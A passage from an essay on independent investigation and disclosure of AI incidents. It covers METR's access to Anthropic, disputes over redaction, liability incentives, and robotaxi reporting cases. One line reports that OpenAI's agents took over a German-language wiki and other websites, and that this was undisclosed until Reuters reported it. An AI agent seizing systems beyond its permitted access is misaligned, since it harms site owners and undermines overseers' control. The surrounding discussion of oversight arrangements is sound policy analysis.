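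Sharing logs also carries a security risk, because someone might use the transcript of a successful break-in to repeat it. Giving it only to trusted investigators reduces that risk, but then they have to protect it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, which gave them computing credits but no confidential files. It also disclosed that in May attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through an accidental opening in its systems.

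Companies' commercial reasons are harder to assess, because a company benefits from secrecy whether or not publication would be dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about training and computing power as examples of what the company can't share publicly. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. This limited METR's ability to give detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that the missing details could help others to accelerate too, but accepted that the cuts made it "harder for others to check METR's work" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's report concerned the pace of development,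 but a company could make the same argument about an agent's transcripts.

One compromise is to let an independent reviewer see the unredacted material and judge the redactions. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR compared the internal and public versions and found the redactions "justified on balance". How far others can trust such a judgement depends on how free the reviewer is to publish an unfavourable one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though it made no cuts.

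Anthropic has since given METR better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have offices and computers at the company. The table compares the three arrangements from 2026:

| Arrangement | What METR could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry at OpenAI, August | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with its researchers | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
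| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | The company's internal version of the report | Anthropic could remove any part or block publication |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design |

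Under the new terms, METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank inspectors have legal powers and METR has access by agreement.

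For many purposes, a company could publish the catalogue entry and keep the log private. Waymo's recall report on the utility pole collision lists the four conditions for the crash but includes no camera images. A rival can build a simulated alley from that description and test its own car. But the rival can't confirm from the report that Waymo identified the right conditions, so somebody independent needs to see the recording.

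### Fear of blame and fear of liability

A nurse who notices that she nearly gave the wrong drug can hide the error by saying nothing. A company may fear lawsuits as much as she fears blame, but it usually has more trouble hiding an error because its systems keep logs, several employees may have read them, and other people may have evidence of their own. Philadelphia's police, for instance, disclosed the false murder tip in a press release. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose, until Reuters reported it, that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other websites.

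However, a company can control evidence in ways a nurse never can. It can decide how long to keep its logs, which of them to search and who can see them, and it can ask lawyers to review every sentence before publication.

Aviation regulators reduced the fear of blame by waiving penalties for pilots who report their own inadvertent errors. A similar waiver for companies would be harder to design. If it covered lawsuits, injured people could lose their compensation. A waiver that covered only regulators' fines would still leave companies with a reason to keep quiet, since they could face jury verdicts like the $243 million one against Tesla.

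Investigators who depend on an invitation also have an incentive problem. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty for companies to admit investigators would remove much of this pressure.

Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash, but it left out the dragging of the pedestrian. Its two federal penalties, totaling $2 million, were for its reporting, not the crash. Losing its California permits probably cost it far more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.
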